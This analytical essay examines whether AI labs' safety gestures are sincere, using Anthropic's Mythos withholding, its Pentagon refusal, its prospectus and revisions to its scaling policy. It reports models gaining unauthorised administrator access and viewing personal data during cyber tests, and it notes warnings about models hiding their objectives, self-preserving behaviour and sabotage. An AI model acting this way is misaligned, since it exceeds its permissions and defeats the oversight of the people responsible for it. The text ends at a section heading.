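Some observers think that Anthropic could not have released the model widely in April anyway. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes this theory as one of three in circulation. Mythos was very large and expensive to run, and on this view Anthropic could offer it to the public only after signing big new deals for computing power. The source is weak and presents the theory as speculation. But Particle News reports that rapidly growing demand had strained Anthropic's computing supply, and that the company responded by securing capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom and renting a large data centre tied to Elon Musk's operations.

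Even if the theory is right, a shortage of computers rarely makes a release impossible. Anthropic could have opened Mythos Preview to everybody with tight usage limits, or charged whatever the highest bidders would pay. The shortage would have reduced what Anthropic gave up, but how much depends on what the same computers earned running its other models, which only Anthropic knows.

On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put a model called Fable 5 on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but automatically passes risky questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on better safeguards, and by June it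 had them. It also had more computing power, or at least contracts for it. We would expect a release at about this time whether Anthropic had been waiting for safeguards or for computing power, so the release doesn't settle which it was.

What happened after June is more informative. Anthropic continued to restrict the version with fewer safeguards, and according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it still offers the latest one only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. A shortage of computers cannot easily explain this, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Anthropic's worry about misuse therefore seems to have had some influence on what it sold. But the remaining restriction is much cheaper than withholding the whole model, since most customers can do their work with the safeguarded version. It still costs Anthropic something. Axios reports that the company deliberately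 made the safeguards cautious at launch, so that some legitimate scientific and security questions would also go to the weaker model.

#### An independent test and a lot of publicity

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network. A real company with a good security team would be harder to attack, but this outside result makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger.

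This helps Anthropic's case less than one might expect. If criminals had used Mythos Preview to shut down a hospital, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits, angry legislators and nervous investors. Even a lab with no concern for other people would have wanted to avoid that. The more dangerous the model was, the better Anthropic's stated reason for withholding it, but the less an insincere lab would have lost by withholding it too.

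The announcement was also excellent advertising. Large companies heard that Anthropic had a model too powerful to sell openly, a few months before its planned share sale. The announcement may have helped with the government too. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, yet within ten days its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing Mythos with senior White House officials. Anthropic called the talks productive and constructive.

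But a lab that publicly describes its own model as a danger to national security makes it easier for the government to justify restricting that model. Anthropic later had to make Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and restored it for a set of American organisations after the government lifted export controls. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, treated the government's power to shut down the company's product as a difficulty for the share sale.

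The ledger for Mythos Preview looks like this:

| Cost or gain to Anthropic | What outsiders know | What outsiders cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: lost general sales | Nine weeks passed before Fable 5 went on sale | How many customers Anthropic could have served, and how many simply waited |
| Cost: free usage | Up to $100 million at list price | How much partners used, and what else the computers could have earned |
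| Cost: donations | $4 million | Very little |
| Cost: government intervention | Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time | Whether a quieter launch would have prevented it |
| Gain: spare computing power | Demand was straining supply | What Anthropic earned with the computers instead |
| Gain: no misuse scandal | The model was good at attacking networks | How likely Anthropic thought a scandal was, and how expensive |
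| Gain: publicity and standing | Famous partners joined, and White House officials held talks | Which contracts, investments and recruits resulted |

The donations are the only item whose cost outsiders can estimate with much confidence, and they are tiny. Overall, withholding Mythos Preview could lose Anthropic billions or make it money, so the decision is weak evidence about the company's convictions, although it may well have been a good one. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was giving access to about 150 more organisations.

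### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon left a much better public record because it went to court. The main source is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not these two.

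On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would stop it from working with the Pentagon's partners and designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Two days later, Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company.

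#### What it cost

Losing the agreement was a small part of what the refusal cost Anthropic. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million, the agreement would have brought in $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February. An evaluator who counted only that loss would have concluded that the refusal cost fairly little.

The designation threatened far more. Anthropic told the court that it feared losing 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, if the measures stood. Over a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

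These figures are forecasts, and Anthropic had a reason to make them large because it was asking a judge for help. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that the designation "has cost" it billions, but the August ruling records that Anthropic feared losing billions if the full measures took effect. They did not take full effect for long, because Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26 and struck most of them down in August.

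Anthropic did worse in another court. The Pentagon had issued a parallel designation under a different law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it in September. MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon said it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's systems, and Lin's ruling does not require it to move back.

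Some of the cost fell on other companies. Figma, which makes design software, had built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that Figma warned investors in May that the dispute might harm its government sales. Figma's losses count as a cost to Anthropic only to the extent that Figma and similar companies become less willing to depend on Claude.

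#### What it gained

The day after the designation, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) connects this to the dispute and to anger at OpenAI, which had just made its own deal with the Pentagon. An Anthropic spokesperson said sign-ups reached a record that week, according to CNN reporting carried by KQ2. Anthropic took advantage of this interest with a feature, released on the day of the designation, that helped people move their chat history from other chatbots to Claude.

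Only some of the new users can be credited to the refusal. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of free users had grown by over 60% and daily sign-ups had quadrupled, but it measures both from the start of the year. Anthropic had also run advertisements during the Super Bowl, and 9to5Mac notes that Claude first entered the App Store's top ten on February 13, two weeks before the designation. Free users also bring in little money directly. Anthropic had mostly sold to businesses and software developers, so each customer it stood to lose was probably worth more than each one it gained.

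Anthropic's standing among AI researchers may have mattered more. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief arguing that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI. Labs compete to hire people like these. But signing a brief doesn't mean someone would change jobs, and outsiders don't know whether the dispute brought Anthropic any recruits.

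| Cost or gain to Anthropic | What outsiders know | What outsiders cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: the Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | How much the Pentagon would have spent |
| Cost: other government and contractor business | Anthropic feared losing billions in 2026, and at least one partner switched models for a contract | How much it has lost so far, and would have lost anyway |
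| Cost: litigation and uncertainty | Two lawsuits, with opposite results on the designations | How many customers and investors quietly stayed away |
| Gain: consumers | Claude reached first place in US downloads | How many stayed, paid, or came because of the advertisements |
| Gain: standing | Researchers at other companies supported it in court | How many recruits or contracts resulted |

The gains were real, but nothing in the record suggests they were close to the billions at stake. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business and elsewhere presents safety as a commercial draw.

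#### Was the refusal for show?

The government thought so. Hegseth called it "a cowardly act of corporate virtue-signaling", and an internal Pentagon memo accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Some evidence supports this view. During the talks, Amodei published a long essay on AI safety in January and gave an interview about it in February. Anthropic had also just abandoned its commitment to pause, so it could have benefited from a visible display of principle. And the two restrictions were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude.

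The private emails available to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California are evidence against the charge that Anthropic wanted a public fight. Amodei had been explaining Anthropic's objections to the Pentagon since December, before most of the press coverage. The talks were respectful, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Anthropic also didn't invent the restrictions for the occasion, since they dated from a time when the Pentagon raised no objection to them.

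Anthropic may still have enjoyed the attention, and someone there may have expected the stand to be popular. This would make the stand a staged gesture only if the expected gains came close to the expected costs.

### Who set the cost

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic controlled almost everything that affected the gesture's cost, including the date of the announcement, the partners, the size of the credits and the price. The main exception was the government's response. Anthropic could also reverse the decision at any time, and it put a safeguarded model of the same class on sale nine weeks later. A lab with this much control can plan a gesture that looks expensive but isn't. Anthropic may not have done so, but too many of the costs and gains are unknown for outsiders to rule it out.

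In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Hegseth chose the deadline and the penalty, and he wanted the penalty to hurt. It's difficult for a company to stage a gesture when somebody else decides what it will lose, particularly somebody who wants to make an example of it. The refusal is better evidence of conviction than the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, both for this reason and because the potential losses were so large compared with any gain Anthropic could reasonably have expected.

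How much conviction Anthropic's refusal showed depends on what it foresaw. Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the designation in person two days before Amodei's public statement, but Anthropic may have thought he was bluffing. Reuters calls the designation unprecedented, and Hegseth's alternative was to declare Anthropic essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a threat. Suppose that losing the agreement was certain to cost $0.1 billion and that the designation would cost another $3 billion. If Anthropic thought the designation was 20% likely, it expected to lose $0.7 billion by refusing. If it thought the designation was 80% likely, it expected to lose $2.5 billion. The refusal would show much more conviction in the second case, but outsiders don't know how likely Anthropic thought the designation was.

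Anthropic may also have expected to settle. The two sides kept negotiating after the designation, and on March 4 a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that they were "very close". If Anthropic did expect a quick settlement, it was risking less than it seemed.

By March Anthropic knew that Hegseth would carry out the threat, and it still kept its two restrictions and went to court. That looks like stronger evidence than the original refusal, but backing down had also become less attractive. Amodei's public statement had committed the company to its position, so a retreat would have disappointed the customers and researchers who had just rallied to it. A retreat might not have worked either. Lin concluded from the government's arguments that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27. If Anthropic had reached the same conclusion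 by March, it lost less by holding firm than the total damage from the designation, because it would have suffered much of that damage anyway.

It is still uncertain how much the refusal will cost Anthropic. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. A victory would reduce that cost, but it wouldn't make the refusal any less sincere, because Anthropic could not have known in February that it would win.

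## Consistent statements and message discipline

Refusing the Pentagon's terms put billions of dollars at risk, but most of what a lab says costs it almost nothing. The consistency test tries to get evidence of sincerity out of this cheap talk by comparing what a lab tells different people. It depends on four assumptions:

1. An insincere lab tells each audience what that audience wants to hear.
2. Different audiences want to hear incompatible things, so an insincere lab ends up contradicting itself.
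3. Somebody compares the statements and notices the contradictions.
4. A sincere lab rarely contradicts itself, because it only has to report what it believes.

A lab that makes consistent statements to everyone is probably sincere if those statements are all true. Police rely on similar reasoning when they question two suspects in separate rooms. But a lab's people can agree on their story beforehand, with help from lawyers and a press office.

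### Consistency without sincerity

An insincere lab can choose one story and have everybody tell it, instead of tailoring its statements to each audience. Coordinating centrally what a lab's people say, so that every audience hears compatible statements, is called message discipline. At a disciplined lab, the press office approves speeches, lawyers read blog posts before publication, and executives rehearse answers to awkward questions. All of them look for contradictions and remove any they find, whether or not anyone believes the story.

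A lab can also keep former employees from contradicting its public statements. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine AI companies by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing such an agreement.

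Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders compare 20 statements from each lab. At an insincere lab with no message discipline, each statement has a 5% chance of causing a contradiction, so the lab has about a 36% chance of avoiding contradictions in all 20. At a sincere lab that lets its staff speak freely, the chance of a contradiction is 3% per statement, and the lab avoids them all 54% of the time. A consistent record then raises an outsider's confidence that a lab is sincere from 50% to 60%. If insincere labs hire good press offices and cut their rate to 0.5%, they avoid contradictions 90% of the time, and a consistent record *lowers* the outsider's confidence from 50% to 38%. The same reversal happens whenever insincere labs coordinate more tightly than sincere ones. If sincere labs hire equally good press offices, outsiders learn nothing from consistency.

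Vague wording can keep a lab's public statements consistent, as a press office does. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute points out that a pause would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries stopped at once on verifiable terms, and that the proposals leave open what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide. A safety campaigner can read this position as support for a pause, while an investor can read it as a sign that no pause is coming soon. A sincere lab might hold the position because stopping alone may only give the lead to a less careful competitor. But an insincere lab could adopt it too, without ever having to contradict itself.

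Honest labs can easily look inconsistent. If a lab lets its researchers publish their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe, one may say 1% and another 30%, both sincerely. The same person may also say different things in different years because the evidence has changed. Contradictions should worry outsiders most when one person, or the lab officially, tells two audiences incompatible things at about the same time.

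### Anthropic's prospectus

In the United States, a company must publish a prospectus before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's became public on October 26, 2026. Investors presumably want to hear that Anthropic will make a lot of money and that nothing terrible will happen, so a lab that tailors its warnings to its audience should be tempted to tone them down in a prospectus.

Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company added that AI systems might take harmful actions on their own because of misalignment (a mismatch between what they pursue and what people intend) or "self-preserving behaviors". According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned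 that it may get worse at measuring how well aligned its models are, because the models are getting better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

Some disclosures were more specific. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to get administrator access, changed system settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

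The risk factors section of Anthropic's IPO filing, which lists what could go wrong, runs to 69,800 words. Mills compares this with 15,600 for Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012, and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. Quantinuum's section is long even though few people worry that its computers could cause human extinction, so much of the length probably reflects how lawyers now write these documents. Many of Anthropic's words also deal with more ordinary matters, such as its enormous contracts for computing power. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) puts the section at about 30% of the filing and complains that it covers harms to other people only as possible costs to Anthropic.

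#### Why liability makes warnings cheap

The State of AI, an online publication, argues that for years Anthropic had unusually little to lose by talking about existential risk, because doing so set the company apart from its rivals. The publication contrasts this with a prospectus, where the company is legally liable for what it tells investors.

This is a good argument about facts. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the prospectus misstates an important fact or leaves out one it should have included, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic had known of nine break-ins and disclosed four, it would have taken a serious legal risk.

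Liability affects general warnings differently. If a company leaves out a risk and the risk then materialises, shareholders will probably sue. If it includes a risk that never materialises, hardly anyone has grounds to complain. Suppose that leaving out a warning would cost a company $2 billion in lawsuits if the danger came about, and that including it reduces the proceeds of the share sale by $2 million. The company should include the warning if it thinks the danger is more than 0.1% likely. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but an executive who thought it was 0.5% would have approved the same warning. (Nobody would sue after human extinction, of course, but they would after a smaller disaster.)

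Anthropic's wording makes the warning even weaker evidence of what the company believes. The sentence about existential risk begins "Concerns have been raised", which is true whatever Anthropic's managers think. "We believe" would have exposed the company to more legal risk, because the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that investors can sue over an opinion in this kind of document if the company did not hold it.

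The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Mills, by contrast, calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning". The two seem to be using different standards, since the prospectus is alarming compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what Anthropic's own researchers say. The consistency test misses this kind of tailoring, because Anthropic can change the emphasis for investors without contradicting anything it has told anyone else.

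Message discipline is also at its most thorough in the prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) names Wilson Sonsini, a large law firm, as working on the share sale, so the finished document is unlikely to contradict itself.

#### What the warnings cost anyway

The warnings carried some risk for the company. Some investors think that talk of doom could backfire by encouraging the White House to take a stake in it, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Others welcome the attention before a share sale, and one says he worries much less about the end of humanity than about security failures that cost money. Anthropic itself warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes.

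Anthropic's political statements may be riskier for the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, describes a passage in which Anthropic tells investors that its positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. Anthropic still expects to keep taking those positions. After its fight with the Pentagon, the danger is real, so the passage is better evidence of conviction than the general warning about humanity.

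But safety is also a selling point for Anthropic. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that any safety-related controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage its business. This undermines the assumption that different audiences want to hear incompatible things. Businesses want AI they can trust, investors want those businesses as customers, and many researchers want to work somewhere careful. An insincere lab could please all of them by constantly talking about safety, so it would have little reason to tailor its message.

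### A researcher who left and two who stayed

Seven weeks before the prospectus came out, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly. He had spent three years on research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He believed Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no other company to be as careful.

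Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, publicly agreed with Coxon that people at the company really do believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

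These statements are much better evidence of belief than the prospectus. Hubinger gave a number instead of a vague phrase like "concerns have been raised". He also made an admission that a press office would be unlikely to suggest a few weeks before a share sale. American securities law restricts what companies may say while they prepare to sell shares, so lawyers usually want staff to say as little as possible. Outsiders don't know whether Hubinger asked for permission, but either he spoke without it or Anthropic let him say something awkward.

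Coxon's testimony is valuable because message discipline is unlikely to explain a point on which a critic and a loyal employee agree. He was accusing Anthropic of recklessness and had no obvious reason to flatter it, yet he confirmed that its staff took the danger seriously. The State of AI reports that he had joined for the company's reputation for safety, and that he called its safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

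There is a more suspicious reading. A resignation attracts attention, and Coxon had only joined Anthropic earlier that year, so he may not have known its leaders well. Hubinger's candour could also help Anthropic recruit people who share his worries. Lansing notes that Amodei publicly affirmed Coxon's concerns, but suggests he had little choice because a draft prospectus confirming them was already on file. Amodei might have agreed without the draft, but Lansing is right that it makes his agreement less informative.

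The researchers' statements show at most that people at Anthropic believe AI is dangerous, which doesn't establish that the company will slow down because of it. Coxon complained that its staff held this belief and raced anyway. In Mowshowitz's similar reading of the prospectus, Anthropic supports slowing frontier development if the whole industry does it, but won't do it alone, and tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI.

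### What labs tell legislators

A chief executive can support "sensible regulation" for years without supporting any particular rule. A lab has less room to be vague about a bill, because it has to back the bill, oppose it, ask for changes or stay out of the debate. Comparing its executives' speeches with its positions on bills is therefore one of the more useful forms of the consistency test.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed "Safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" among its main findings. It concluded that at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, leaders' reassuring public messages did not match the companies' commercial conduct or stance on legislation. The three cases are quite different.

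OpenAI's record is the easiest to check. In 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to license AI developers and require outside audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI also opposed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. It later claimed to support "reverse federalism", roughly the idea that matching state laws can add up to a national standard. The Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI for backtracking on Illinois legislation within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political group that spends on elections and opposes strict state regulation of AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given the group money personally, which allows OpenAI to say the spending isn't its own.

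Altman may have changed his mind between 2023 and 2025. His public warnings became milder over the same period, which is at least consistent with his shift on legislation. A cynic would reply that licensing looked more attractive in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead and the burden would have fallen mainly on companies trying to catch up. The quick reversal on Illinois is harder to explain as a gradual change of view, although a lab can also change its position because the bill has changed.

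At Google DeepMind, the gap is between the lab and the rest of Google. Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, has said that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told a 2025 summit in Paris that "The biggest risk could be missing out." The Institute's reviewers found Google "largely uncooperative on policy". Hassabis may be sincere, but he doesn't control Google's lobbyists.

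Elon Musk has no such excuse at xAI, because he controls it. He personally supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but the reviewers found that his company was silent on most policy questions and showed no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Silence is appealing partly because it lets a company avoid contradicting itself. Musk also told jurors during his lawsuit against Altman that AI "could kill us all", but frightening them about a rival's technology might have helped his case.

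The Institute left Anthropic out of this finding and credited it with generally positive engagement on policy. Elsewhere, though, the Institute noted that Amodei's warnings had sharpened while the company's commitments had weakened. Anthropic's record on legislation is less consistent than its slogans. It opposed the original version of SB 1047, although Amodei later wrote to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation.

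Lansing, citing *Politico*, writes that in October Anthropic's representatives were quietly promoting their own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing finds the threshold shocking and thinks Anthropic wants to keep control of its own regulation. But SB 53 also uses 50 deaths or serious injuries in its definition of a catastrophic risk, which makes the number less strange. Lobbying privately for this power is broadly consistent with Anthropic's public support for regulation. Whether the bill is as strong as the rhetoric depends on details such as who decides that a risk is imminent.

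Anthropic also told investors that the regulation it supports could limit its products and slow its growth. Investors would presumably rather not hear this, so the disclosure is evidence of sincerity. Anthropic could still be acting out of self-interest, because a rule that slows it could slow its competitors more.

### Private assurances that the policy was binding

Outsiders can compare speeches, filings and bills, but private conversations usually leave no record. A dispute about Anthropic's safety framework shows how much this matters.

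When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky defended the change online. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that the policy bound Anthropic "to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. (In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has himself tied to his ship's mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens.) A longstanding critic of the company replied that this was much more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had told the critic so more than a dozen times. According to the critic, when asked about an older, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, the employees had pointed to the policy as the explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold Anthropic.

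The critic made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments over the years had seemed clear and consistent. Another participant disagreed, pointing to a report in which Karnofsky described commitments to delay AI development if safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky replied that he had always seen such commitments mainly as a route to regulation. The report also discussed escape clauses, which would release a lab from its commitment if a competitor not following similar rules was close to building more capable models.

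Karnofsky thought it was probably partly true that people had relied on a promise, even in choosing their careers. But he was surprised that people had offered so few specifics about who had promised what, and he couldn't recall hearing such assurances himself. The main quotation he had seen came from Hubinger, who said critics were misusing it. Hubinger had been responding to people who said the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. He thought it was clear, but he had not promised that the policy would never change. The critic replied that a lab hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes.

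On a charitable reading, the employees described the policy as they understood it and expected revisions to improve the details rather than remove the central promise. On a suspicious reading, Anthropic benefited from assurances that went further than its leaders intended to go. The leaders could have allowed this by leaving the assurances uncorrected, without telling anyone to give them.

If the critic's account is accurate, the employees passed a demanding version of the consistency test by giving the same answer in more than a dozen conversations, apparently without a script. This is good evidence that they believed what they said, but their belief was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do. Many people at a lab can be sincere about a commitment that its leaders regard as provisional, and an outsider who talks only to the staff will hear a consistent story.

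### Which statements are hardest to fake

The table ranks kinds of statement from hardest to easiest for an insincere lab to produce. A statement can be hard to produce because the lab would have to coordinate many independent people, or because a false one would be expensive.

| Kind of statement | Difficulty of coordinating it | Cost of falsifying it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific facts in a prospectus | Low, since lawyers check every line | High, since investors can sue | Reveals events rather than beliefs |
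| Positions on named bills, and political spending | Moderate | High, since the lab may get the law it asked for | Labs can work through trade groups or executives' own donations |
| Agreement between a departing critic and current staff | High | Moderate, since both put their reputations at stake | Reveals what staff believe, not what leaders will do |
| The same private assurance from many employees | High, unless the lab briefed them | Low, since there is usually no record | Depends on the listener's memory |
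| General warnings in a prospectus | Low | Low, since the law rewards excessive warning | A lab that thinks the risk is tiny would include them too |
| Executives' speeches, essays and interviews | Low | Low, unless somebody keeps track of them | Executives can change the emphasis for each audience |
| Vague or heavily conditional support for a pause or for regulation | Low | Almost none | Almost no conduct would contradict it |

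The order of the top two rows is debatable. Courts can punish a false figure in a prospectus more directly than anyone can punish a misleading position on a bill. But outsiders will usually learn more about a lab's intentions from its position on a bill, because a lab that campaigns for a rule it secretly dislikes risks helping that rule pass.

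## Preannounced conditions that are vague or revisable

Unlike speeches and filings, which describe what a lab believes now, a preannounced condition states what the lab will do later, so outsiders can check it against events. It also leaves the lab fewer excuses, which hurts an insincere lab more than a sincere one because the insincere lab expects to need them.

### The seven parts of a condition

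A complete condition has seven parts. A lab that leaves any of them vague may be able to claim later that it kept its word.

| Part | What it settles | An excuse that vagueness allows |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What has to happen | "The model is capable, but not dangerously capable" |
| Measurement | How anyone would find out | "Our tests didn't show it" |
| Judge | Who decides whether it has happened | "We looked into it and concluded that it hadn't" |
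| Deadline | When the lab must test, decide and act | "We're still working on it" |
| Consequence | What the lab must then do | "We did respond, by adding a warning" |
| Escape clause | What releases the lab | "Our competitors weren't being careful either" |
| Amendment rule | How the lab can change the other six | "That was the old policy" |

If each part independently had a 20% chance of being loose enough to let a lab out, the lab would have a 79% chance of finding at least one way out. If each part had a 5% chance, the lab's chance would be 30%.

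A lab can get out of a promise to pause in several ways, some less expensive than others. Suppose that keeping the promise would cost the lab $5 billion, while breaking it openly would cost $3 billion in lost trust, invoking an escape clause $1 billion, and amending the policy beforehand $200 million. A lab that cares only about money will amend the policy. However strict the rest of the policy is, such a lab would keep the promise only if doing so cost less than the least expensive way out, which here is $200 million.

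### Anthropic's policy, part by part

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The early versions sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models.

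The table compares the stopping conditions in version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) with those in versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.4 (2026).

| Part | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model shows warning signs of needing the next safety level | Anthropic cannot show that a model is below a capability threshold | A model can automate AI research, and either Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
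| Measurement | Tests that give warning well before the danger point | Tests that Anthropic chooses, plus a written case | Analysis and argument in a published Risk Report |
| Judge | Anthropic's own staff | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, with the board and an outside trust in some cases |
| Deadline | Tests every three months or fourfold increase in training effort | Tests every six months or fourfold increase | A report every three to six months |
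| Consequence | Pause training or delay release | Temporary safeguards, or a pause if they fall short | Delay "as needed" |
| Escape clause | An extreme emergency | A competitor passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Amendment rule | Board approval, with publication beforehand | The same | Board approval, with publication by the day the change takes effect |

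The 2025 trigger was well designed because Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would be of little help to novices trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It turned on the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that the model was dangerous, which is good evidence that the policy influenced what the company did.

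A second threshold applied once a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic then had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The remaining one was much higher, requiring roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

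In July Anthropic specified that the overall pace of progress has to rise. If AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed drastically, that would not count as a doubling. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress is not. It had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had decided that the model was below the old threshold. Still, Anthropic has twice settled where a threshold lies in a way that suits it, as its models were getting closer to that threshold.

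#### Tests and deadlines

Anthropic's 2023 rules required it to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still about sixfold below the danger point, so that it couldn't pass that point between tests. But nobody knew how to build tests with a reliable sixfold margin. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic then dropped the sixfold requirement.

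Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the extra days had made the tests better, and it changed the interval to six months. The three-day delay hardly matters, but a tracker that recorded only missed deadlines would have listed that delay in 2024 and not the change that let Anthropic test half as often. In fairness, outsiders know about these lapses because Anthropic volunteered them, much as Bevan and Hood's "saints" would.

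#### Who decides, and what follows

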